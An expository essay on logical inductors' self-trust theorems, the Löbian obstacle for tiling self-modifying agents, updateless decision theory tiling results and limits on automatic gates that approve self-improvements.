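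A logical inductor learns partly by thinking, and on any particular day its credences may break the laws of probability. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an inductor has not yet learned how "and" works for two sentences φ and ψ. On day 17 it gives "φ and ψ" a credence of 0.12 and ψ a credence of 0.01, so its credence in φ given ψ would be 1,200%. Its present and future credences therefore need a connection other than conditioning, and trading provides one. The inductor's credences double as prices for shares that pay $1 if a sentence is true. If they kept disagreeing with its own forecasts of its later credences, an efficient betting strategy, or trader, could make unlimited profit from the difference, which cannot happen to a logical inductor.

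### Naming a later day

The theorems about later credences allow almost any choice of later day. A deferral function f assigns a day f(n) to each day n and meets two conditions:

- f(n) is greater than n.
- A program can compute f(n) in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in f(n).

The functions n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ all qualify, and so do some that grow far faster. The second condition ensures that by day f(n), there has been enough time to work out that f(n) is the chosen day. Suppose a rule picks the next day if the 2ⁿth digit of π is even, and the day after that if it is odd. If there is no fast way to find such digits, the chosen day will pass before anyone can identify it, so this rule is not a deferral function.

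The inductor must estimate today a number that its own program will produce on day f(n). It can't run the program that far, but it can write down a description of the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues call this description a logically uncertain variable, which is a formula that exactly one number satisfies according to the inductor's axioms. The description refers to the later day as "f applied to n" because the number f(n) could be too long to write out.

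The inductor's expectation on day $n$ of a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1, written $E_n(X)$, is the average of its $n$ credences that $X$ exceeds 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n.

Suppose the inductor thinks its later credence in some sentence is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. On day 4, the credences to be averaged are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the expectation is 0.625. On day 10, with finer steps, the expectation is 0.5, which is the true average. The inductor also has an expectation for the truth value of a sentence φ, written $\mathbb{1}(\varphi)$, which is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. This expectation approaches the inductor's credence in φ.

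### No expected net update

Take any deferral function f and any list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on whose nth entry a program can write down in a number of steps polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$P_n(\varphi_n) \approx_n E_n\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big),$$

where $\approx_n$ means that the difference between the two sides tends to 0 as n grows. They call this result "no expected net update". It corresponds to the weaker rule that follows from the reflection principle, on which present credence equals expected future credence.

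The rule that a reasoner's current credence should equal her expected later credence is too weak to count as self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in φ who is sure that she will later have time to find out whether φ is true, and that she will react insanely to the answer, giving φ a credence of 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. Her expected later credence is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so she satisfies the rule. But she expects her error, measured as squared distance from the truth, to rise from 0.25 to 1.

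The problem also arises at credences other than 0.5. Suppose the π program has a credence of 0.1 that a remote digit is a 7. It expects its later credence to be 0 if the digit is a 7 and 1/9 if it is not. Its expected later credence is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, which satisfies the rule, even though the program expects to rule out 7 whenever 7 is the right answer.

A natural way to exclude such cases is to require, for every threshold p, that

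$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p,$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from a small error". If the reasoner learns only that she will be more than 90% confident of φ, she should now become at least about 90% confident of it. The reasoner who expects to react insanely fails this test, because if her later credence is 1, then φ is false.

### A sentence about a later credence

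A logical inductor also fails this test, and Garrabrant and colleagues argue that it should. The diagonal lemma gives a list of sentences χₙ, each provably equivalent to "my credence in χₙ on day f(n) will be below 1/2". The student who will pass only if she doubts herself tomorrow is in the same position. If the later credence is 1/2 or more, χₙ is false. The inductor's axioms refute the combination "χₙ is true and my later credence in it is at least 1/2" for every n, so the inductor learns to give that combination a credence near 0. Its present credence in χₙ, conditional on its later credence being above 1/2, should therefore be about 0, but the test requires at least 1/2.

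The inductor still trusts its later judgment here. On day f(n), its credence in χₙ will be extremely close to 1/2. If such credences kept falling clearly below 1/2, the sentences would be true and a trader could profit without limit by buying shares in them. If they kept landing clearly above 1/2, a trader could profit by selling. The inductor will not be able to tell which side of 1/2 its credence is on. The condition "my later credence is at least 1/2" gives the present self that information, so the present self can judge χₙ better than the later one, much as someone who has seen the answer to one question can do better on it than a better-informed friend.

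### The self-trust theorem

The remedy is to let the present self know the later credence only approximately. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp condition "x is above y" with a continuous indicator of width δ:

$$\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(x > y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le y \\ (x-y)/\delta & \text{if } y < x \le y+\delta \\ 1 & \text{if } x > y+\delta. \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.7 and a width of 0.1, the indicator takes these values:

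| Later credence | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

The indicator is never positive for a credence at or below the threshold, but it gives only partial weight to credences just above it. The self-trust theorem then states that

$$E_n\Big(\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\Big) \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n \cdot E_n\Big(\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\Big).$$

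Here f is any deferral function, and efficient programs list the sentences φₙ and the positive widths δₙ. The thresholds pₙ may also depend on the inductor's credences up to day n, as long as the dependence is continuous. The symbol $\gtrsim_n$ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right tends to 0 as n grows. Dividing both sides by the expected indicator gives roughly the requirement above, but the theorem uses a product because the expected indicator might be 0.

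Suppose the threshold is still 0.7 and the width 0.1, and the inductor gives credence 0.4 to its later credence in φ being 0.9, credence 0.2 to its being 0.75 and credence 0.4 to its being 0.3. The expected indicator is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.5, so the right side is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the inductor expects its later credences to be well calibrated, the left side is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.435, and the inequality holds. If it expects its later self to be overconfident, so that φ is true only half the time in the first two cases, the left side falls to 0.25 and the inequality fails, and an inductor cannot keep making such forecasts indefinitely.

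With a continuous indicator, the sentence χₙ is no longer a counterexample. Suppose the inductor thinks its later credence in χₙ is equally likely to be 0.4999 or 0.5001. With a sharp threshold at 1/2, the left side of the inequality is 0, since χₙ is false whenever the later credence is above 1/2. The right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the inequality fails by 0.25. With a continuous indicator of width 0.01, a later credence of 0.5001 gets a weight of only 0.01. The left side is still 0, but the right side drops to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025 and shrinks towards 0 as the later credences get closer to 1/2.

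If the threshold is slightly lower, say 0.48 with the same width, both 0.4999 and 0.5001 get full weight. The present self then learns that the later credence is close to 1/2 or higher, but not which side of 1/2 it is on. It expects χₙ to be true half the time, so the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.48. Garrabrant and colleagues write that an inductor asked for its credence in the sentence answers "very low" given a later credence of exactly 0.5, but "roughly 0.5" given one extremely close to 0.5.

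### How the proof works

The proof first establishes the inequality for the inductor's expectations on day f(n), then uses that result to establish it for day n. αₙ denotes the value of the indicator, which depends on the credence in φₙ on day f(n).

1. On day f(n), the inductor knows its current credence in φₙ almost exactly, because its errors about its own credences tend to 0.
2. The credences of day f(n) also fix αₙ, so on that day the inductor can treat it as a known number. Its expectation of $\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot\alpha_n$ is therefore close to its credence in φₙ multiplied by αₙ. By step 1, its expectation of the quantity "my credence in φₙ today, multiplied by αₙ" is close to the same number.
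3. If αₙ is positive, the credence is above pₙ. So the credence multiplied by αₙ is always at least pₙ multiplied by αₙ, and the inductor's expectations come to respect this.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together imply that on day f(n), the expectation of $\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot\alpha_n$ is at least pₙ times the expectation of αₙ, apart from a vanishing error.
5. A theorem called preemptive learning carries this back to day n. If an inductor's price for the nth item on an efficiently written list will always reach a certain level at some later time, its price on day n already approaches at least that level.

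If preemptive learning failed, a trader could keep buying the underpriced items and selling them when their prices rose. For self-trust, the trader needs to recognise day f(n) when it comes, so f has to be a deferral function.

The proof relies on the later self knowing its own credences and on trades between the two days yielding no lasting profit. It doesn't assume that the later credences are accurate, but other theorems give reasons to think the trust is deserved. For instance, the inductor's credence in a sentence converges to 1 if the axioms prove it and to 0 if they refute it.

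### Expecting to become more accurate

The self-trust theorem is a one-sided consequence of the same reasoning that leads to a two-sided one, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "no expected net update under conditionals". Let w be any weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can describe as a continuous function of the inductor's credences up to day f(n). Then

$$E_n\big(\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot w\big) \approx_n E_n\big(P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\cdot w\big).$$

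Bundles of goods illustrate a more general version. If the inductor considers only the cases in which it will later value a bundle at more than 70 cents, its current estimate of the bundle's worth in those cases matches the value it expects to give the bundle later in those cases.

A short calculation leads from here to the original demand for self-trust, that a reasoner should expect its later beliefs to be more accurate. Write c for the credence in φₙ today and Q for the credence on day f(n), and use Q itself as the weight. The theorem then implies that the expectation of $\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot Q$ is close to the expectation of Q². The squared error of the later credence is

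$$\big(\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n) - Q\big)^2 = \mathbb{1}(\varphi_n) - 2\cdot\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot Q + Q^2,$$

so its expectation is close to c minus the expectation of Q². The expected squared error of today's credence is c − c². Since Q has an expectation close to c, and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, the expectation of Q² is at least about c². In the limit, the inductor therefore expects its later credence to be at least as accurate as today's. It expects a real improvement whenever it expects its credence to move by an amount that does not shrink to nothing.

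### Comparison with the earlier principles

A logical inductor violates van Fraassen's reflection principle for χₙ but satisfies a blurred version of it. Suppose a continuous weight is positive only when the inductor's later credence in φₙ is between 0.79 and 0.81. The two-sided theorem then implies that the inductor's present estimate of how often φₙ is true in those cases is in or very near that range, unless it gives those cases almost no credence.

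This is stronger than the threshold trust that Dorst and colleagues proposed, which lets the present self be more confident than the later one. An inductor has little need for that extra confidence, unlike the viewer of the unmarked clock, because its errors about its own credences vanish over time. Learning roughly what its later credence will be therefore tells the present self little that the later self doesn't already know.

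According to van Fraassen (1995), most of the critics' examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would be dysfunctional when he heard the sirens. Such cases don't arise for the inductor, but only because the theorem takes the later credence to be the number that the inductor's program mathematically yields on day f(n). If someone tampers with the computer that runs the program, it may display a different number, which the theorem gives no reason to trust. The inductor also doesn't forget theorems, because its stock of them only grows.

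The comparison with the soundness schema is more favourable to the inductor. Löb's theorem limits a consistent proof system's trust to sentences it already proves, but the inductor can also trust its future beliefs about sentences it now doubts. Consider a list of sentences saying that later and later digits of π are 7s, and choose f so that the inductor will have computed the nth of these digits by day f(n). On day n it gives the nth sentence a credence of about 0.1. But its credence conditional on being clearly more than 95% confident of the sentence on day f(n) is at least about 0.95. If it knows what its later self will conclude, it can therefore rely on that conclusion without having seen the computation behind it. However, it gains only high credence, and the theorem allows for an error on any given day.

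### Believing that the theorem source is consistent

A logical inductor receives theorems from a separate program, which derives them from axioms such as those of Peano arithmetic. Trusting this source is different from trusting the credences the inductor will form by its own reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the source is consistent, then for any computable function f, the inductor's credence on day n that there is no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols tends to 1 as n grows. Andrew Critch's slides on the work include functions as large as Ackermann(n, n), which eventually outgrows any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

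Each of these claims is a theorem that a long enough check would confirm, and the inductor can write it down quickly by describing f(n) instead of calculating it. If the credences stayed too low, a trader could profit without limit by buying shares in the claims and waiting for the checks to finish. The inductor therefore comes to believe each claim by day n, though the check may take far longer.

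A logical inductor can acquire the same belief about stronger systems. An inductor that receives only theorems of Peano arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction in standard set theory within any computable length, if set theory is consistent. A program that assumed every system to be consistent until it found a contradiction would do equally well at this. But if an efficient program lists systems that are all inconsistent, the inductor's day-n credence that the nth system is inconsistent tends to 1 as n grows, even when the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then. The simpler program would keep assuming that these systems were consistent until it found the contradictions.

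None of this conflicts with Gödel's second theorem, because each of these claims concerns a particular proof length. The axioms neither prove nor refute the general claim that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction. The inductor's credence in that claim therefore converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, which need not be high.

This trust in consistency differs from trust in truth. Suppose the source works from the axioms of Peano arithmetic and the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. An inductor that learns from it becomes nearly certain that Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction, but also, for each computable function f, that no contradiction has a proof of f(n) symbols or fewer.

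### A given day, and every later day

The theorems in this section describe what happens as n grows and guarantee nothing about any particular day. Someone could replace an inductor's credences on the first million days with nonsense, including absurd forecasts of its own behaviour, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds on how quickly an inductor converges are uncomputable, so we have no general way to calculate when its trust becomes reliable. If the π program were an inductor, the theorems would cover its forecasts about a whole list of remote digits, but not its forecast today about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit.

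The theorems also take one deferral function at a time. The error may vanish at a different rate for each function, so they don't establish a day from which the inductor trusts all its later selves. One way to ask for trust in every later day at once is to ask about the limit that the credences approach, $P_\infty(\varphi)$. No deferral function reaches this limit, and it need not be computable. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some inductor based on Peano arithmetic has both of these properties for every sentence φ:

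- Peano arithmetic proves that $P_\infty(\varphi)$ exists and lies between 0 and 1.
- The inductor's expectation of $P_\infty(\varphi)$ approaches its credence in φ.

The first property alone is easy to arrange. We can modify the inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed so that it sets every credence to 0 forever if the theorem source ever turns out to be inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this change never takes effect and the credences are the same as before. Peano arithmetic can now prove that the credences have a limit, because they converge in the usual way if Peano arithmetic is consistent and are eventually all 0 if it is not.

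But this inductor lacks the second property. For example, its credence in 0 = 0 tends to 1. As far as Peano arithmetic can establish, the limit of that credence is 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The inductor's expectation of the limit therefore tends to its limiting credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which is below 1. If this limiting credence is 0.8, the inductor still becomes nearly certain that 0 = 0. For any deferral function f, it also expects to be nearly certain of it on day f(n), but it expects its credence in the limit to be 0.8.

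Garrabrant suggested starting instead with an inductor that accepts a new sentence only if it is consistent with the sentences already accepted. Peano arithmetic could then prove that the program is a logical inductor for some consistent theory, without identifying the theory. A reader posted a proof for a similar construction but then found that one step was false.

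## From trusting future beliefs to trusting future actions

A logical inductor trusts its later credences but never has to act on them. An agent, meaning a reasoner that also chooses actions, has to decide what its later self should be free to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft published by MIRI. Their agents take an action only when they have a proof that it is acceptable. They can also create successors, which may be new programs or edited versions of themselves, and this counts as an action too. An agent design is tiling if agents with that design have no motive to give their successors a different one, so the design repeats from one successor to the next, like tiles on a floor.

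A successor is often worth creating because it will find actions that the original agent would have missed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopted the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which says that an agent must be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions. Someone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program. Someone who can't predict its moves may still know that they will be legal and aimed at winning. An agent needs this kind of general knowledge about its successor.

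### Approving a copy of oneself

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows what goes wrong with a simple design. The agent has a default action and a clever but untrusted component, the suggester, which proposes alternatives. Each proposal must come with a proof, in some theory T such as standard set theory, that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is invalid. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can be confident that this agent does at least as well as its default, however bad the suggester is.

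Now suppose the suggester proposes a rewrite. The new version has the same design, with its own default and suggester, and it checks proofs in a theory T′. To approve the rewrite, the agent has to prove the following in T:

1. The new default is at least as good as the old one.
2. The new version will either take its default action or take an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
3. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the new default, then it is.
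4. So whatever the new version does will be at least as good as the old default.

Line 1 may be easy to prove, depending on the rewrite. The agent can prove line 2 by reading the new code. Line 3 is part of the soundness schema for T′. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem implies that T can prove line 3 for all actions only if it already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the new default. The new default would then be the worst option available, making it a poor choice.

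Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The agent cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, although the same argument convinced its designers to build it. If the agent could foresee the particular proof its successor will rely on, it could check that proof itself and would not need line 3, but the Vingean principle rules out such foresight.

An agent that refuses all rewrites still faces the problem, because it will be acting on its own proofs tomorrow. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, rewrites any part of its code once it proves that the rewrite is better than carrying on as it is. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine must therefore prove something about how well it would do by carrying on. But it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, in which case it might approve anything, including,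 by luck, the best possible plan. So it can't prove that any given rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

### Theories that run out and theories that do not

The simplest way to make line 3 provable is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites its descendant uses T₀ and can't approve another successor. An agent that starts with all the Tₙ combined also runs out, because its first successor must use some particular Tₙ, which allows only n more rewrites.

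The weaker theories also prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules. Peano arithmetic proves, for each particular height, that every hydra of that height eventually dies, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. Adding its soundness schema makes the general proof possible. If an agent with the schema handed over to a successor with plain Peano arithmetic, the successor couldn't prove the general result.

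One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's ways around this is an endless series of theories, each of which contains Peano arithmetic and trusts the next. If that trust is unrestricted, the series is inconsistent, because T₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising every index by one. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it ends up trusting itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore let Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Each theory can check this condition for any given n but cannot prove it for every n, so the index-raising argument fails. However, T₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n, and from this it can prove that set theory contains a contradiction. An agent using T₀ would believe that such a proof of a contradiction exists, while confirming that each number it checked was not the number of one.

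Their main workaround, which they called parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory for every generation. It adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and one axiom scheme:

$$\text{if } \kappa > 0 \text{ and this theory proves } \varphi(\kappa), \text{ then } \varphi(\kappa - 1).$$

We can show that the theory is consistent by induction on the value of κ. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so every theorem is true. If every theorem is true when κ is n, then the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1, because any φ(κ) that the theory proves holds at n. So every theorem is also true when κ is n + 1, and therefore for every value of κ.

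An agent might take an action only if it can prove that the action leads to no disaster within the next κ steps. Its successor has the same theory and the same rule but starts one step later. If the successor proves that its own action is safe for κ steps, the axiom lets the first agent conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the step that has already passed gives the κ steps the first agent needs. If κ is 0, there is nothing to guarantee. The first agent can therefore approve a successor with exactly its own theory, and that successor can do the same.

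The formula lets each generation of agents trust the next, but only an outside observer, who knows that the theorems hold for every value of κ, can conclude that the agents are safe for a thousand steps, or a million. To conclude that they are safe for a thousand steps, the agents would have to prove that κ is at least a thousand. But if their theory proved even that κ is above 0, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe something about κ.

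### Putting it off for ever

Weakening the theory at each step can keep an agent from putting off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons, "If I don't press now, then at the next step I will either press the button or have found a proof that it will get pressed anyway. Either way it gets pressed, so I need not press it now." Each later version reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky had called this the procrastination paradox.

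The second half of the agent's reasoning moves from "my later self will have a proof" to "it will be so", which is the soundness schema again. Agents that use the endless series of theories above make this mistake. The agent at stage n trusts the proofs of the agent at stage n + 1, so it proves that the button will get pressed and leaves it alone, as does every agent after it. Each theory in the series is consistent but proves something false. An agent with ordinary set theory cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring back the paradox. They also report that the 2013 credences of Christiano and colleagues, which satisfy the schema about open intervals, lead to the paradox in almost the same form.

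The system with κ avoids the trap. Suppose its agent may leave the button alone only if it proves that the button will be pressed within κ steps. The agent can't rule out that κ is 0, which would leave no time, so it presses the button.

A discussion titled *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* contains the objection that the agent's argument is an induction with no base case. If the chain of successors has to end, because the universe is finite or because the designers built in a countdown, then one of the agents presses the button. The objector doubted that a task could be put off forever in real life. The objector is right about the missing base case, and the weakening theories are one such countdown. An agent that starts with T₇ can put the task off at most seven times. But it can also approve at most seven rewrites, so this remedy keeps the limit that the workarounds were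 meant to remove.

A better compromise restricts what later proofs can establish. In 2013, Benja Fallenstein found an infinite series of theories that prove only truths, in which each theory trusts the next for claims of the form "every number passes a certain mechanical check". "At no time does the agent destroy the world" can have this form, since one can check it moment by moment. "At some time someone presses the button" does not, so the agent can't use this trust to justify procrastinating. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total reward also fit the form if rewards are computable and later ones count for less and less, because the rewards after any given date can then add only a known amount, which shrinks as the date gets later. Agents of this kind can approve an unlimited series of rewrites. They still have to reason about the world by formal proof, which Fallenstein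 and Soares concede is unrealistic except perhaps for an agent's own source code.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) starts from the fact that Löb's theorem does not carry over to credences. It replaces proof with expected utility and defines trust as a preference. It divides an agent's life into moments, with one decision at each. One moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if the earlier moments of an agent that has them trust the later ones, relative to a list that includes modifications that would remove those properties. This notion of trust is close to the total trust of Dorst and colleagues, in which one person is content to let another's opinions settle her decisions.

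Some familiar ways of choosing do not tile. Suppose Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that maximises expected utility given everything it has observed will refuse. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to rewire itself to pay.

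Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the motive for rewiring. The agent always takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, judged by its original credences. Demski and colleagues study two versions. UDT 1.0 considers only the agent's current observation and picks the response to it with the highest expected utility. UDT 1.1, which came later, chooses a policy that specifies a response to every possible observation.

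An agent that follows UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a green and a red button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It wins $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being green, then pressing green has an expected value of 10q dollars and pressing red has an expected value of 5(1 − q) dollars, so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3. It might press red both times and win only $5.

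The three theorems differ in how much the agent has to reason about its later choices.

| Theorem | Rule | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UDT 1.1 | Policy fairness | The agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification |
| 2 | UDT 1.0 | Policy fairness, policy coordination | The agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action |
| 3 | UDT 1.0 | Limited self-modification, fine-grained fairness, faith in the joint best choice, action coordination, knowledge of its own rule | The same as for theorem 2 |

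Policy fairness means that the value of a policy depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. Some assumption like this is needed, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for not modifying themselves. Theorem 1 then follows easily, because for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, and by fairness the two are equally good. But here a single calculation fixes every choice in advance, so the agent never has to trust itself at another time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover successors whose actions the agent cannot foresee.

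UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open. Theorem 2 adds policy coordination, the condition that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of its responses, judged on its own, is at least as good as the agent's actual response. This rules out the trap with the buttons. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the result because the agent's trust comes directly from a bold assumption that its decisions are good, rather than from how it makes them.

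### The proof of the third theorem

Theorem 3 requires the agent to reason about its own rule. Suppose that in the morning it could solder a wire so that in the evening it will give a certain response, b. Call the soldering m, and let m′ be a pretence of soldering that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. The theorem assumes the following:

- Limited self-modification: m changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not itself a self-modification.
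- Fine-grained fairness: m is worth exactly what m′ is worth given that the agent will respond with b anyway.
- Faith in the joint best choice: consider the best pair of a morning action and an evening response. With the best morning action, "whichever evening response belongs to that pair" is worth at least as much to the agent as any pair it could name.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the best evening response, judged singly, is also the one that belongs to the best pair with an unmodified morning action.
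- Knowledge of its own rule: the agent is certain that in the evening it will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know what that is.

The proof compares soldering with the best that the agent can do in the morning without modifying itself:

1. Soldering is worth the same as m′ together with the evening response b (fine-grained fairness).
2. This is at most the value of the best unmodified morning action together with b, since m′ is one of those actions.
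3. That in turn is at most the value of the best pair of an unmodified morning action and any evening response.
4. The best pair is worth no more than the best unmodified morning action together with "whichever evening response belongs to the best pair" (faith in the joint best choice).
5. That evening response is the same as "whichever response my rule selects in the evening" (action coordination).
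6. The agent already knows that it will respond as its rule selects, so this condition adds nothing (knowledge of its own rule). What remains is the plain value of the best unmodified morning action.

Soldering is therefore worth no more than leaving the wire alone. The agent reaches this conclusion without predicting how it will respond in the evening, as the Vingean principle requires.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption in line 4. Suppose the best evening response the agent can name now is worth $6, but the agent has credence 0.1 that it will slip in the evening and choose a response worth nothing. It then values its unnamed evening choice at 0.9 × $6 = $5.40. The assumption fails, and the agent would pay up to 60 cents to solder the wire. To satisfy the assumption, the agent must value a choice it can't yet identify at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best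 one. Demski and colleagues make this criticism themselves. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

The nested expectations in the proof also require the agent to have credences about its own credences, which raises the paradoxes of exact self-knowledge. A logical inductor handles such credences, and its self-trust theorem is similar to line 4 but concerns beliefs, so Demski and colleagues hope to rebuild the result on that basis. They face two difficulties. First, an updateless agent defers to its earliest credences, and a logical inductor's earliest credences can be almost anything. Second, the agent's policy would have to respond to its entire state of belief, but a sentence describing that state is longer than any sentence to which the inductor has yet assigned a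 credence. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the second difficulty. It is still a conjecture that further conditions would then yield a tiling theorem.

The limit on self-modification may be partly permanent. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax it a good deal, but an agent that learns from experience can't find out how well a change to all its future behaviour works, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

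### Judging any change that anyone proposes

A tiling theorem concerns an agent that considers modifications to a design it understands. In practice, a system may receive proposed changes of any kind and need an automatic check, or gate, that accepts or rejects each one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and reject every other change.

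Moser and colleagues use a simple measure of quality: a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. If the present program scores 0, a contrarian replacement can run the gate on itself and output 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. They acknowledge that for a single gate their theorem comes close to restating a classical result, Rice's theorem.

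They also rule out some apparent ways around the problem. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains any, still fails on some lists, even if it can read the code that generates them. Letting the gate toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time doesn't help either, because a program without coins could work through every possible sequence of tosses and calculate the probability of each answer. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct a proposal that the gate gets wrong, but such a proposal still exists.

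It is easy to meet one of the two requirements by giving up the other. A gate that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. A more useful gate, like the Gödel machine, accepts a change only with a proof that it is an improvement. If its proof system is sound, it accepts no bad changes, but it misses infinitely many improvements. Proving that a replacement is better requires proving that the present program never outputs 1, and no program can list all the programs that never output 1.

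Moser and colleagues also identify a case in which a gate can meet both requirements. If quality means performance within a fixed number of steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, it can run them all and compare the results. The contrarian proposal fails because it would have to run the gate inside itself, which takes more steps than the limit allows. But the gate guarantees improvement only by this limited measure, and a series of changes can improve that measure while making the program worse. In their construction, each accepted change makes one more task fast and one more task impossible. The figures for ten tasks are as follows.

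| Changes accepted | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved later | Tasks never solved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The score the gate uses rises from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks solved falls from 10 to 5, even though nobody has tried to deceive the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and a person reviewing the changes might notice it too. The impossibility theorems do not cover gates that consult people, but they do not show that people judge well either.

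These limits differ from the Löbian obstacle. A gate fails here because it must handle every possible proposal, including ones written to defeat it, and a designer can reasonably accept a gate that handles fewer. The Löbian obstacle arises even when the only proposal is an exact copy, which is harmless.

### Is reliability enough?

These requirements may seem too strict. People trust colleagues and their own future selves without proof, relying on evidence that the person is usually right. An agent could likewise test a successor and approve it if it did well. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to self-improving language models, replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

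Yudkowsky's answer is that small chances of catastrophe accumulate quickly over a long chain of successors. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the 2013 draft, the aim was for each modification to add no significant, independent chance of catastrophe, not to achieve a feeling of absolute safety. The table gives the probability of getting through a series of modifications without a failure.

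| Risk at each modification | 100 modifications | 1,000 modifications | 10,000 modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An agent that tests each successor and is 99.9% sure of it has good reason to approve any one of them, but should also expect a failure somewhere in the first thousand. To be confident of 10,000 modifications, it would need the chance of failure at each to be about one in a million, which ordinary testing can hardly establish. A proof, however, is as reliable as its axioms, so if they are true, the thousandth proof is no riskier than the first, apart from errors in checking.

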